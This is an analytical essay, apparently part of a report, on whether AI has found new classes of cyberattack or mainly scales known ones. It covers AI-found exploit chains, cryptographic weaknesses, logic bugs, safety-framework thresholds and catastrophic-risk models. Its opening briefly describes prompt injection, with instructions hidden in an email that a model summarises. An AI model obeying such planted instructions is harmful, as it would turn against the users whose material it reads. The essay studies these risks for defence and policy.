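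AI systems have made one fairly new kind of attack possible by giving attackers a new target. In prompt injection, which Bengio and colleagues describe among the attacks on AI systems themselves, an attacker manipulates a model through the material it reads, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the model will summarise. This could be called a new class of attack, or a relative of SQL injection, since both rely on a system treating data as commands. Either way, people discovered it, and this section is about whether an AI system has discovered a class of attack.

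### New chains and a disputed label

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described five attack chains that an unreleased research model had built. One works in Chrome and one in Safari, and each needs a single click from the victim. The third gets past the lock screen of an Android phone, the fourth remotely disables a Windows computer, and the fifth takes over a Linux machine without the user doing anything.

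In April, Mythos Preview had not managed to write a working remote exploit for the Linux kernel. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the autumn Claude found a kernel flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and used it to gain full control of a laboratory machine, which may be the same case. WannaCry spread widely because its exploit worked remotely and needed no click, so this result matters a great deal for concerns about the scale of attacks. It adds little to the concern that AI is inventing new kinds of attack, because Anthropic presents all five attacks as chains of steps, and a new chain is only modestly novel.

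The best-known candidate from web security is the HTTP/2 Bomb, an attack that the security firm Calif found with OpenAI's Codex, a tool for programmers. HTTP/2 is a set of rules that browsers and websites use to exchange data. According to Radware's *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades*, the attack combines techniques that were about ten years old but that human researchers had failed to connect. Radware argues that AI can be dangerous without inventing a new category of threat, even though the company sells protection against attacks and could easily have advertised this one as new.

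*A First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Detected in the Wild*, from another security company, Cognyte, does call semantic logic flaws "a new vulnerability class", because language models can now work out what a developer intended and which parts of a system the developer trusted. This is an important new way of finding flaws, but mistakes about trust, such as the one behind the two-factor login exploit that Google discovered, are an old kind of flaw.

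The processor attacks by Trujillo and Yan and by Schwarzl and colleagues are among the most striking attacks of 2026. Each extends Spectre to new situations or makes it faster, so they would belong to a known class even if an AI system had found them without help.

### Attacks on encryption

Attackers who defeat encryption usually exploit a mistake in the program that implements it, not a flaw in its mathematics. Mythos Preview had already found many such programming mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model had also found weaknesses in the mathematics of two algorithms.

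One of them, HAWK, is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, so they based it on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids appear to be extremely hard to solve without a secret key. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had noticed. An attacker can use it to recover the secret key of HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for researchers, in about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

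Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the model needed 60 hours to halve the strength of HAWK's keys, and that each of the two discoveries cost about $100,000. Cryptographers normally measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength reduces the work by far more than half. For example, breaking a key with 100 bits of strength would take about 2^100 steps, while breaking one with 50 bits would take about 2^50, or 1.1 quadrillion times fewer.

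The other algorithm is AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128, one version, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack shortened versions to see how much safety margin is left. Claude made an existing attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits, by removing a guessing step. The attacker would still need an impractical number of messages scrambled under the same key. The full ten rounds remain unaffected, and neither result threatens a product in use.

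A third result followed on 30 November, after two weeks of rumours, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older and very common encryption method. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, explains that Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One describes new ways a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. The results in the other three support the security of lattice encryption. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer as saying the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

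These results are more inventive than the attacks on browsers and web servers, since experts had examined HAWK for years without finding its symmetry. But Claude found a new way to defeat an assumption that defenders knew they were making. Designers of a cryptographic scheme say openly that its security depends on a certain mathematical problem being hard, and they publish the scheme so that others can try to prove them wrong. In this respect the results resemble return-oriented programming, which Shacham used to show that existing code was far more useful to attackers than defenders had believed.

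The table compares the main candidates and separates the AI's work from the work that people did.

| Candidate | The AI's part | People's part | Degree of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks on browsers and operating systems (Anthropic) | Found the flaws and built the chains | Ran the model | New chain |
| HTTP/2 Bomb (Radware) | Connected old techniques | Calif ran the search | New chain |
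| Key recovery for HAWK-256 (SC Media) | Found the symmetry and did most of the work | Directed the work and checked it | New technique |
| Faster attack on shortened AES (SC Media) | Did most of the work | Directed the work and checked it | New technique, built on an older one |
| Quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA (Martin) | Found the methods | Anthropic tested whether they threatened real systems | New technique, in theory only |

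An attack of a known class can still be disastrous. If somebody found a fast way to break RSA on ordinary computers, bank transfers and software updates around the world could become unsafe, even though it is well known that RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic discover encryption flaws with AI* reported on 6 December that the two companies had used AI to find flaws in encryption that protects the internet, told the US government, and brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption. Moving early is sensible even if nobody can exploit the flaws yet, so the decision is only weak evidence of a practical attack. Because cryptographers knew which assumption might fail, they had prepared replacements in advance.

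### Looking for bugs that don't crash anything

Anthropic's first large searches with Mythos Preview favoured memory corruption bugs, partly because a tool could confirm them automatically. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, December 2026) addresses logic bugs, which such tools miss. A program has a logic bug when it breaks the rules it is supposed to follow, which programmers call invariants.

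Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, explains why these bugs are so hard to detect. One tool can test every program for violations of a rule that applies to all of them, such as the rule that a program must not use memory it has released. But some rules are specific to one program. An election system, for example, should let each voter vote only once, but a general tool doesn't include that rule. If someone votes twice, the system counts the extra vote without crashing or corrupting memory. Often nobody has written the rule down, so anyone looking for violations has to infer it from the code.

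Anthropic tested four ways of using a model for this. In agentic code review, the model reads the source code, forms a theory about what might be wrong and tests it. In informal correctness proofs, the model tries to prove in ordinary mathematical language that the code is correct, and any step it can't complete may point to a bug. The other two methods add a model to older techniques. In fuzzing, the model supplies checks for the fuzzer to apply. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns, like the *x* in algebra, instead of actual values, so that a solver can calculate which inputs would lead to a forbidden result.

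*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers tested a model on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Nine were in the database program SQLite and the rest were in software that reads images or compresses data. The model received the unfixed code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. A grader then ran each input through both the old and the repaired version, and if the results differed, the model had found the bug. Each method had three attempts at each bug, in two settings. In the blind setting, the model had to work out which rule the bug broke, while in the informed setting the researchers told it the rule.

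| Method, using Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The figure for symbolic execution overstates what the method contributed. The model found the 13 bugs while reading the source code to prepare, and the symbolic execution tool itself confirmed only two. The methods that left the model to read and reason did best, and the specialised tools added very little. With 21 bugs, the gap between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, but the gap between either and zero is less likely to be.

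Newer models found many more of the bugs in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this progress may be recall. Antipov reports that when the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, the newer ones remembered some of them.

Recall can't explain the bugs that nobody had reported before. During the test, the models found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the same programs. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. The researchers also searched other software, and in macOS the model found a flaw in a helper program that the Finder, the file manager, runs with full administrative rights. According to Antipov, any user of the computer could have taken ownership of system files and then gained full control. Apple's newer hardware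 memory protections would not have prevented this, because the attack doesn't corrupt memory. Apple has fixed the flaw and attributed it to a race condition, a well-known type of mistake in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

The Linux bugs were in the verifier, a part of the kernel that checks programs for safety. A feature called eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, and the verifier first inspects each one and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. Claude tried to prove that the verifier never accepts an unsafe program and found more than 100 cases in which the proof failed. One was a bug that had been in the kernel since 2020 and let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. The verifier applied a correct rule about memory addresses to a comparison that looked at only half of the address, so it approved a dangerous read.

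Rust, a programming language that many developers chose because it prevents memory corruption, had a similar problem. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, should reject any ordinary Rust program that could misuse memory. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes a five-line program that the compiler accepts even though the program reads memory it has already released. The bug dates from April 2019 and was one of several dozen that Claude found in the compiler. Rust's maintainers had already listed about 178 similar problems. Anthropic regards these as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, because a programmer would have to write very unusual code to trigger them by accident.

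These finds are impressive, but the flaws belong to known classes. Race conditions, for example, are standard textbook material. The developers of the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler put so much effort into their checks because they knew that safety depended on them. The flaws in Linux and Rust are still unusual because programmers rely on these checks to prevent memory corruption everywhere else, so a mistake in one of them can weaken many programs whose own code is correct.

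### Why the missing check matters for invention

A model can suggest possible flaws far faster than people can examine them, so the usefulness of its suggestions depends on how quickly they can be tested as well as how often they are right. Suppose it suggests 10,000 flaws, of which 100 are real. A tool that tests one per second would sort them all in under three hours, while a specialist who needs an hour for each would take more than five years of full-time work.

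Anthropic's researchers had this problem with Rust. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the study, is not an expert in the language, so he asked experienced Rust developers to confirm the five-line program before reporting it. According to Faisal, Carlini was holding back other candidates until someone had checked them, so that maintainers wouldn't get a flood of bad reports.

The test on the 21 old bugs avoided the problem only because people had already found and fixed them, so the grader could recognise a success by comparing the old code with the repaired code. An undiscovered logic bug has no repaired version to compare. Recognising an undiscovered attack class is even harder because someone first has to suspect that a certain thing could go wrong, as with Rowhammer.

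Informal proofs found 8 of the 21 bugs when the model wasn't told the rule and all 21 when it was. Telling the model the rule also told it roughly where to look, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of knowing the rule. Still, the result suggests that models are already very good at finding violations of a rule they know and much less reliable at working out which rule matters. Finding a new attack class depends on the second skill, because no one can tell a model which rule an undiscovered class will break.

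There is reason to expect this to change. The rise from one bug to 15 in the blind test came from models getting better at inferring unwritten rules, unless most of it was recall. Proofs may be an especially promising way to find new attack classes, because anyone who tries to prove that a system is safe has to state what the proof assumes. A proof that one program can't read another's data might assume that the processor leaves no trace of discarded work, and a researcher who questioned that assumption would be on the way to discovering Spectre. A model could list such assumptions for thousands of systems and suggest an experiment to test each one. The experiments would again give the model a way to check its guesses, since each either produces the result the proof rules out or doesn't.

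### A famous assumption that AI overturned

A computer can verify a complete mathematical proof line by line, a kind of check that most of computer security lacks. Mathematics is also where AI has most clearly shown that experts had believed something false. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that theoretical computer scientists had relied on for decades.

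One of these concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps. Researchers had found slightly faster methods, but none that lowered the exponent, and many assumed that none existed. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. They used both assumptions to argue that a long list of other problems must be hard too.

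Claude discovered the algorithm that proved them wrong. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some theoretical encryption designs that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed a faster way to solve the problem, first for typical cases and then for all of them. It produced 16 million tokens, or word fragments, without human intervention. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, derived further results from it and wrote the paper. Claude later verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

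Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both puzzles into a question about multiplying two tables of numbers, in which only some entries of the result matter. Calculating those entries one at a time was too slow, and so was using a fast method to calculate the whole result and ignoring the rest. The new algorithm starts with a fast method from 1982 and leaves out the operations that only help to produce unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this approach with other formulas and failed. The approach works with a formula from 1981 because of the way that formula happens to be arranged.

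This is good evidence for one step in the argument that a superhuman AI would invent unforeseen attacks, namely that a better searcher finds things that very capable people have missed. It is weaker evidence for the most important step, that the AI would notice assumptions nobody had stated. The assumption about 3SUM that Claude showed to be false was already famous, with a name and a large literature, and researchers had stated it in precise terms so that someone could test it.

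The result isn't an attack, either. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992 steps instead of *n*². For a billion numbers, the ratio between the two is

(10⁹)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

so the new method saves about 1.6 per cent of the work. This ignores constant factors, meaning the cost of each step, and a complicated algorithm could easily lose more than 1.6 per cent there. For the saving to reach one half, *n*^0.0008 would have to equal 2, which requires a list of 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376. The universe contains far too few atoms to store it. A small improvement can lead to larger ones, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect better exponents. But a result that overturns a field's beliefs can leave every computer exactly as secure as it was the day before.

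### Two worries on one ladder

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two for cybersecurity. A model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It counts as Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a goal.

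The High level is therefore mainly about scale. Bengio and colleagues quote OpenAI's general definition of High, which refers to models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Critical covers both scale and new kinds of attack. A model could reach Critical by finding only buffer overflows, if it found enough of them in important systems, so a power company couldn't tell from the label alone whether to install patches faster or to question how its equipment works. "Novel strategies" is also broader than new attack classes, because it might include a new chain of ordinary flaws.

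The other two companies used different structures in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels partly by a model's knowledge and capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set Critical Capability Levels in several fields and used early-warning alerts for models that might be getting close to one.

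| Company | Model | Placement in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT-Agent | High capability |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | AI Safety Level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning alert |

Bengio and colleagues give these as examples of precautions against chemical and biological weapons. The examples show how companies decide when they are unsure, though they are not evidence about hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its models were dangerous enough, and Anthropic's tests had not shown that Opus 4 had reached the relevant level, but both companies added the safeguards because they couldn't rule out the danger.

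That is a reasonable rule when tests can eventually settle the matter. For scaled exploitation they can, at least roughly, because testers can count the flaws a model exploits or the simulated networks it takes over. OpenAI's own search of the Linux kernel, which produced 948 working exploits, looks like a clear case of High under the 2025 wording. No comparable test exists for new attack classes. A company that treated every model as Critical until it had ruled out the ability to invent one would have to treat all its strong models that way indefinitely, but if it waited for proof of that ability, the proof might come from a real attack.

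Putting both risks on a single series of thresholds also implies that a model will become good at ordinary attacks before it can invent new ones. That may be the usual order, but it isn't guaranteed. A model trained mainly for mathematics or chip design might find a strange property of a processor and still be poor at breaking into a company. The two risks also need different safeguards. Watching for suspicious accounts and restricting access to a model can slow mass exploitation. If a model discovers a new class of hardware attack during a company's own research, the company urgently needs to keep the finding secret and warn the manufacturers, who may need years to respond. Separate thresholds for mass exploitation and for inventing new attacks would make it easier to see which preparations are missing.

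### What would count as a new class

The clearest case would be an attack that works on systems with no flaw of any known kind. For example, a model might find a way for one program to read another's data, and engineers might confirm it but find no mistake in either program or in the operating system. They then discover that none of the design documents or security proofs mentions the assumption that failed. If the same method also works on products from unrelated manufacturers, it is a class of attack rather than a peculiarity of one design. Spectre would have passed this test in 2018, but HAWK's symmetry would not, because it affects only one scheme and the designers had stated what they were relying on.

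To credit the discovery to AI, one would also need a record of who had the decisive idea. If a researcher suggested that the processor's power supply might leak information and the model worked out the details, the researcher would deserve most of the credit. The record for 3SUM is unusually good because nobody intervened while the model was working. One would also need to search older publications, since the model may have read about the effect in a forgotten paper on hardware reliability. Engineers, for example, knew about the fault behind Rowhammer for at least two years before anyone published an attack.

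Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether an attack belongs to a new class, because an assumption tends to look obvious once it has failed. Manufacturers and security teams could reduce this problem by making a dated list now of the assumptions their systems' security depends on. A later attack would be a strong candidate for a new class if it broke an assumption missing from every list, and a new technique at most if the assumption was already listed.

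Criminals or a hostile state might find a new kind of attack first and keep it secret. Defenders would then see break-ins at well-run, fully patched organisations using equipment from different makers, and investigators would find no flaw to explain them. Stolen passwords and ordinary zero-days can leave much the same evidence, so investigators would have to rule those out before they had reason to suspect a new kind of attack.

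## Which worry carries more catastrophic risk

Both new attack classes and waves of ordinary attacks can fall short of catastrophe. Spectre affected billions of devices but did hardly any known harm, and WannaCry disrupted English hospitals for about a week. To cut off electricity, water, hospital care or payments across whole countries for weeks, an attack would have to reach many systems, make many of them fail at once and keep them from recovering quickly. Each failure would also have to do serious harm, and a capable attacker would have to want this outcome. On these five factors, exploiting ordinary flaws at scale looks like the larger catastrophic risk today, mainly because attackers don't have to discover anything new first. A new class could do more damage if a capable attacker who wanted to cause a catastrophe found it, and it may become the larger risk once defenders have removed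 most ordinary flaws.

### The five factors

| Factor | New attack class | Scaled exploitation of known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reached | From one old product to nearly every computer, though the attacker may need access to the machine first | Many products, if the attacker has a flaw for each or one shared flaw |
| Failures at once | Many, if the systems rely on the same broken assumption | Few if the attacks are unrelated, many if they share a flaw or an attacker coordinates them |
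| Time to repair | Possibly years, if the fault is in the hardware | Hours to months, depending on how fast owners install fixes |
| Harm per system | Depends on what the system does | Depends on what the system does |
| Willing attacker | Must find or steal the discovery and be ready to reveal it by using it | Needs much less skill, so more groups qualify |

The harm from a single failure does not make either worry more serious. A hospital that loses its patient records suffers the same harm whether the attacker used a default password or a new class of attack, as Spectre once was.

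The other factors affect one another. Suppose attackers close 1,000 of a country's 10,000 pharmacies at an even pace over a year, and each reopens after three days. On a typical day about eight are closed, and customers go to another one nearby. If all 1,000 close on the same morning and the country's technicians can restore 50 a day, the last one reopens after 20 days. The number of attacks is the same, but launching them all at once also makes the repairs take longer.

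### Equal averages, unequal extremes

Imagine that a society's essential systems contain 1,000 separate flaws. Attackers exploit each flaw with probability 0.1, and each exploited flaw disables a different 0.1 per cent of the systems. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1% = 10%

If the flaws are independent, the loss will nearly always be close to the expected 10 per cent of systems. The standard deviation of the number of exploited flaws is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, which is equivalent to 0.95 per cent of systems. The loss will fall between 8 and 12 per cent about 95 times in 100, and the chance that it reaches 15 per cent is roughly one in two million.

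If every system instead uses a component with the same flaw, attackers still succeed with probability 0.1, but success disables everything. The expected loss is still 10 per cent, but the actual loss will be either nothing or every system. A society might manage with a tenth of its systems down, because the others can take over some of the work and help with repairs, but if they all fail, none are left to do this.

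The example doesn't depend on whether the shared flaw is a new attack class and the 1,000 flaws are known ones exploited at scale. The shared flaw could be a missing length check in Windows, which is a known type of flaw, and the 1,000 could include a new class that works on only one maker's old routers.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption when AI does the searching. Suppose attackers have a one-in-ten chance of getting a much better tool this year, and they exploit each of the 1,000 flaws with probability 0.55 if they get it and 0.05 if they don't. The expected loss is again 10 per cent (0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%), but the chance of losing more than half of the systems is now about one in ten, even though no two systems share a flaw.

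| Situation | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent flaws | 10% | 0.95 points | Practically zero |
| 1,000 flaws and a possible better tool | 10% | 15 points | About 10% |
| One shared flaw | 10% | 30 points | 10% |

An extreme outcome requires something that many systems have in common, such as a component, an assumption about hardware, or an attacker who has suddenly become much more capable.

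### What essential services have in common

A few institutions carry much of the traffic in American wholesale payments, the large transfers that banks make to one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a study by Eisenbach and colleagues, who found that an attack on the five most active banks would affect about a third of the network by value. An attacker could break into each bank in a different, ordinary way, so this scenario needs neither a new attack class nor a shared flaw. The damage could also spread to banks whose computers still work. The paper also cites Duffie and Younger, who describe a "cyber run", in which an attack destroys confidence and panic spreads as in a bank run.

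Popular software also concentrates risk. One exploit for a common component affects every organisation that uses it at once, according to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026). AI may add to this risk. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that if a few AI systems write most new software, programs from unrelated companies may contain the same mistakes. Two water companies could then have the same flaw even if they use none of the same products. According to the paper, a similar danger arises if many organisations rely on a few AI systems for defence, although a few companies already dominate the security market.

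### What a new class would add

Defenders have usually found some of the flaws that attackers find in a known attack class, but they have found none in a new one, so at first attackers can use every flaw they discover. Existing mitigations may not help either. Blocking the execution of injected data, for example, does not stop Spectre, because Spectre injects no instructions.

Repair could be the worst problem. If the fault lies in a processor, the manufacturer has to design a corrected one and customers have to buy it. If organisations replace their computers every five years at a steady pace, 60 per cent of the exposed machines are still in use two years after the corrected processor goes on sale. Software can often reduce the danger in the meantime, as it did with Spectre, but researchers kept finding ways around those defences.

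A new attack class also has a drawback for its owner, because using it widely reveals it to defenders. An intelligence agency that could read any rival's secrets would risk losing that ability if it used the same method to black out a city, so it would have good reason to save the method for quiet theft or a major war. An attacker that expects to need the method only once, such as the power-seeking AI that Yudkowsky fears, would not have that reason to hold back.

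Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether the advantages of a new attack class outweigh its rarity. Suppose a willing attacker with a suitable new class would be five times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one with a large stock of ordinary flaws. The two risks would then be equal if willing attackers were a fifth as likely to have the new class as to have the stock of ordinary flaws. At the end of 2026, AI can demonstrably supply that stock, but nobody has publicly shown that it can supply a suitable new class.

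This could change quickly. In April 2025, Guo and colleagues left attacks on cryptographic protocols out of their analysis because they considered them beyond AI's abilities at the time. Fifteen months later, Anthropic announced that Claude had found mathematical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms. The findings weren't new attack classes, but they show how soon claims about what AI can't discover may go out of date.

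### What scale adds

Mass exploitation of known attack classes needs no breakthrough, because AI has already found thousands of ordinary flaws and done much of the work in real intrusions. php2shell showed that one such flaw can affect most of the web. Repairs are also falling behind. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 of the flaws (12 per cent). The true share may be higher, because some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling the company, and others may have received their reports only recently. Still, an attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws before maintainers fix them.

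A published patch doesn't protect an organisation that hasn't installed it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ too few security staff and patch slowly. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor login. Many such businesses have avoided trouble because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time.

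AI changes that calculation. If an attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, it is profitable on average only if a success brings in more than *c*/*p*. At $2,000 per attempt and a 2 per cent chance of success, the attacker needs more than $100,000 from each victim who pays. If AI cut the cost to $200 per attempt, anything above $10,000 would be enough. A dental practice that could never pay $100,000 might well pay that much. Murphy and Stone also mention the threat of prison, which deters some profitable attacks and which AI doesn't remove.

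Attackers are also getting faster. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. A company that always patched within 14 days would have been a week ahead of an attacker who needed three weeks from the patch. The same company would be exposed for about 13 days to an attacker as fast as Mythos Preview, which wrote one Linux exploit in under a day. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that slow organisations will need to become faster than today's best defenders.

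Most of these businesses could close for a month without endangering a country, but some supply water or electricity. Murphy and Stone quote Andrew Lohn as saying that small organisations with inadequate security budgets often include providers of critical infrastructure.

They also expect many firms to invest in defence only after suffering substantial damage. That is bad for the early victims, but it means a gradual rise in ordinary attacks would push organisations to improve before anyone could bring them all down together. They would get no such warning from a sudden jump in attackers' abilities, or from a new attack class that its discoverer kept secret until the day of the attack.

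### What holds attackers back

Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, disputes that better bug-finding will bring a matching rise in attacks. Attackers want money, secrets or influence, and they choose the easiest way to get them. Most can already get these with phishing, stolen passwords and published flaws, so a shortage of new flaws doesn't limit them. Saxe points out that people made similar predictions about chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes. These tools are now almost free and easy to use, yet their effects have been much smaller than in the most alarming forecasts.

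A reader commenting on the essay challenges this record with official American figures showing that losses to internet fraud rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. That is about 38 per cent a year, not the 20 to 30 per cent the reader gives. Guo and colleagues cite studies that found increases of 135 per cent in social engineering (manipulating people) and 260 per cent in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, and the reader says losses had been rising steadily since 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

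Saxe is probably right about the typical attacker, who is the right one to study for predicting next year's ransomware cases. But catastrophic risk depends much more on unusual attackers. Saxe suggests asking which groups could use a new model to do things they couldn't do before. A group that wants mass destruction but lacks the skill is a strong candidate, since phishing and stolen passwords haven't been enough for it to cause that destruction.

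In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gives a different reason for expecting less from cyberattacks. Maschmeyer argues that a gain in speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two, because an attacker has to work in secret through somebody else's system. Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control covers the attacker's command of both the target system and the effects. A summary in Lawfare explains that learning how the system works takes time, and that victims who discover the intruder can cancel passwords, patch flaws and remove the malware. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that it held.

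NotPetya fits the theory, since much of its cost fell on companies far from Ukraine. A state that wants to force a concession from one enemy has good reason to avoid such a weapon. But an attacker who wants as much destruction as possible can give up control over who gets hurt, so the theory is much less reassuring about such attackers. Even the most reckless attacker needs some control over the target, though. Wiping office computers is fairly simple, but keeping a power station from restarting requires detailed knowledge of its equipment.

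AI could weaken the trade-off by reducing the time it takes to learn about a target, since many copies of a model can study different networks in parallel. Some of the delay also has human causes. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command operations that could help within hours take weeks or months because of how the organisation is built, not because of the technology. Maschmeyer defended the theory in a 2022 Lawfare reply to a critic, Jason Healey, arguing that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. The need for secrecy still gives this view some support, because in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

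### What the risk models measure

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on the effect of AI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of large infrastructure facilities and espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected damage per year comes from four factors:

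attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine human experts estimated how AI would change the factors in one scenario. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to produce more estimates, which a human expert checked for implausible values. AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the rise. Because the factors multiply, if AI increased each of four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

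These results only weakly support the worry about scale. The experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The study also predates Mythos Preview, so its account of AI's abilities is out of date.

We can't tell from the models which worry is more catastrophic, because of how the researchers chose and measured the scenarios. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, which practically excludes a new class. None of the nine scenarios is a worm or a shared flaw that brings down many organisations together. The main measure, expected damage in dollars, would also rate 1,000 independent flaws and one shared flaw as equally bad. This omission is serious because *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* cites research on past losses which found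 that extreme losses are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and that shared suppliers and platforms played a large part.

### How proofs could change the answer

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, instead of testing it on examples. It used to take experts years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the startup Theorem.

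The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, where the tests feed data into a library. The proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The proof checker Rocq verified each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

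The verification project took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If such proofs covered most software, and everyone installed the verified versions, even an excellent bug-finder would find few memory-corruption bugs.

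However, the proofs apply to a simplified computer that runs a self-contained program, one step at a time, on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", which are different processor families. Leip's team announced a proof for a complete run of an x86 program eight days after Anthropic's report. Proofs for x86 programs are harder. One routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the x86 version that the team analysed, but 14 in a simpler RISC-V version. The x86 proof assumes a specific processor and no interference from outside the program.

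Rowhammer breaks that requirement because it lets one program flip bits in another's memory. Spectre is consistent with the property Claude proved, because a program can exit normally while the processor leaks its secrets. OpenNET lists abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks outside Anthropic's model, along with problems that arise when a program does several things at once or loads shared code as it runs.

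The proofs don't cover most logic bugs either, since these rarely make a program crash. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and name the proven properties instead. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) add that the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system, now that AI makes proofs easy to produce.

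Over time, proofs could still make new attack classes the larger source of catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this risk consists of 10 units from known classes and 1 unit from new ones that nobody has described. If proofs, safer programming languages and faster patching remove 95 per cent of the risk from known classes, half a unit remains. The total falls from 11 units to 1.5, but the share from new classes rises from 9 per cent to 67 per cent.

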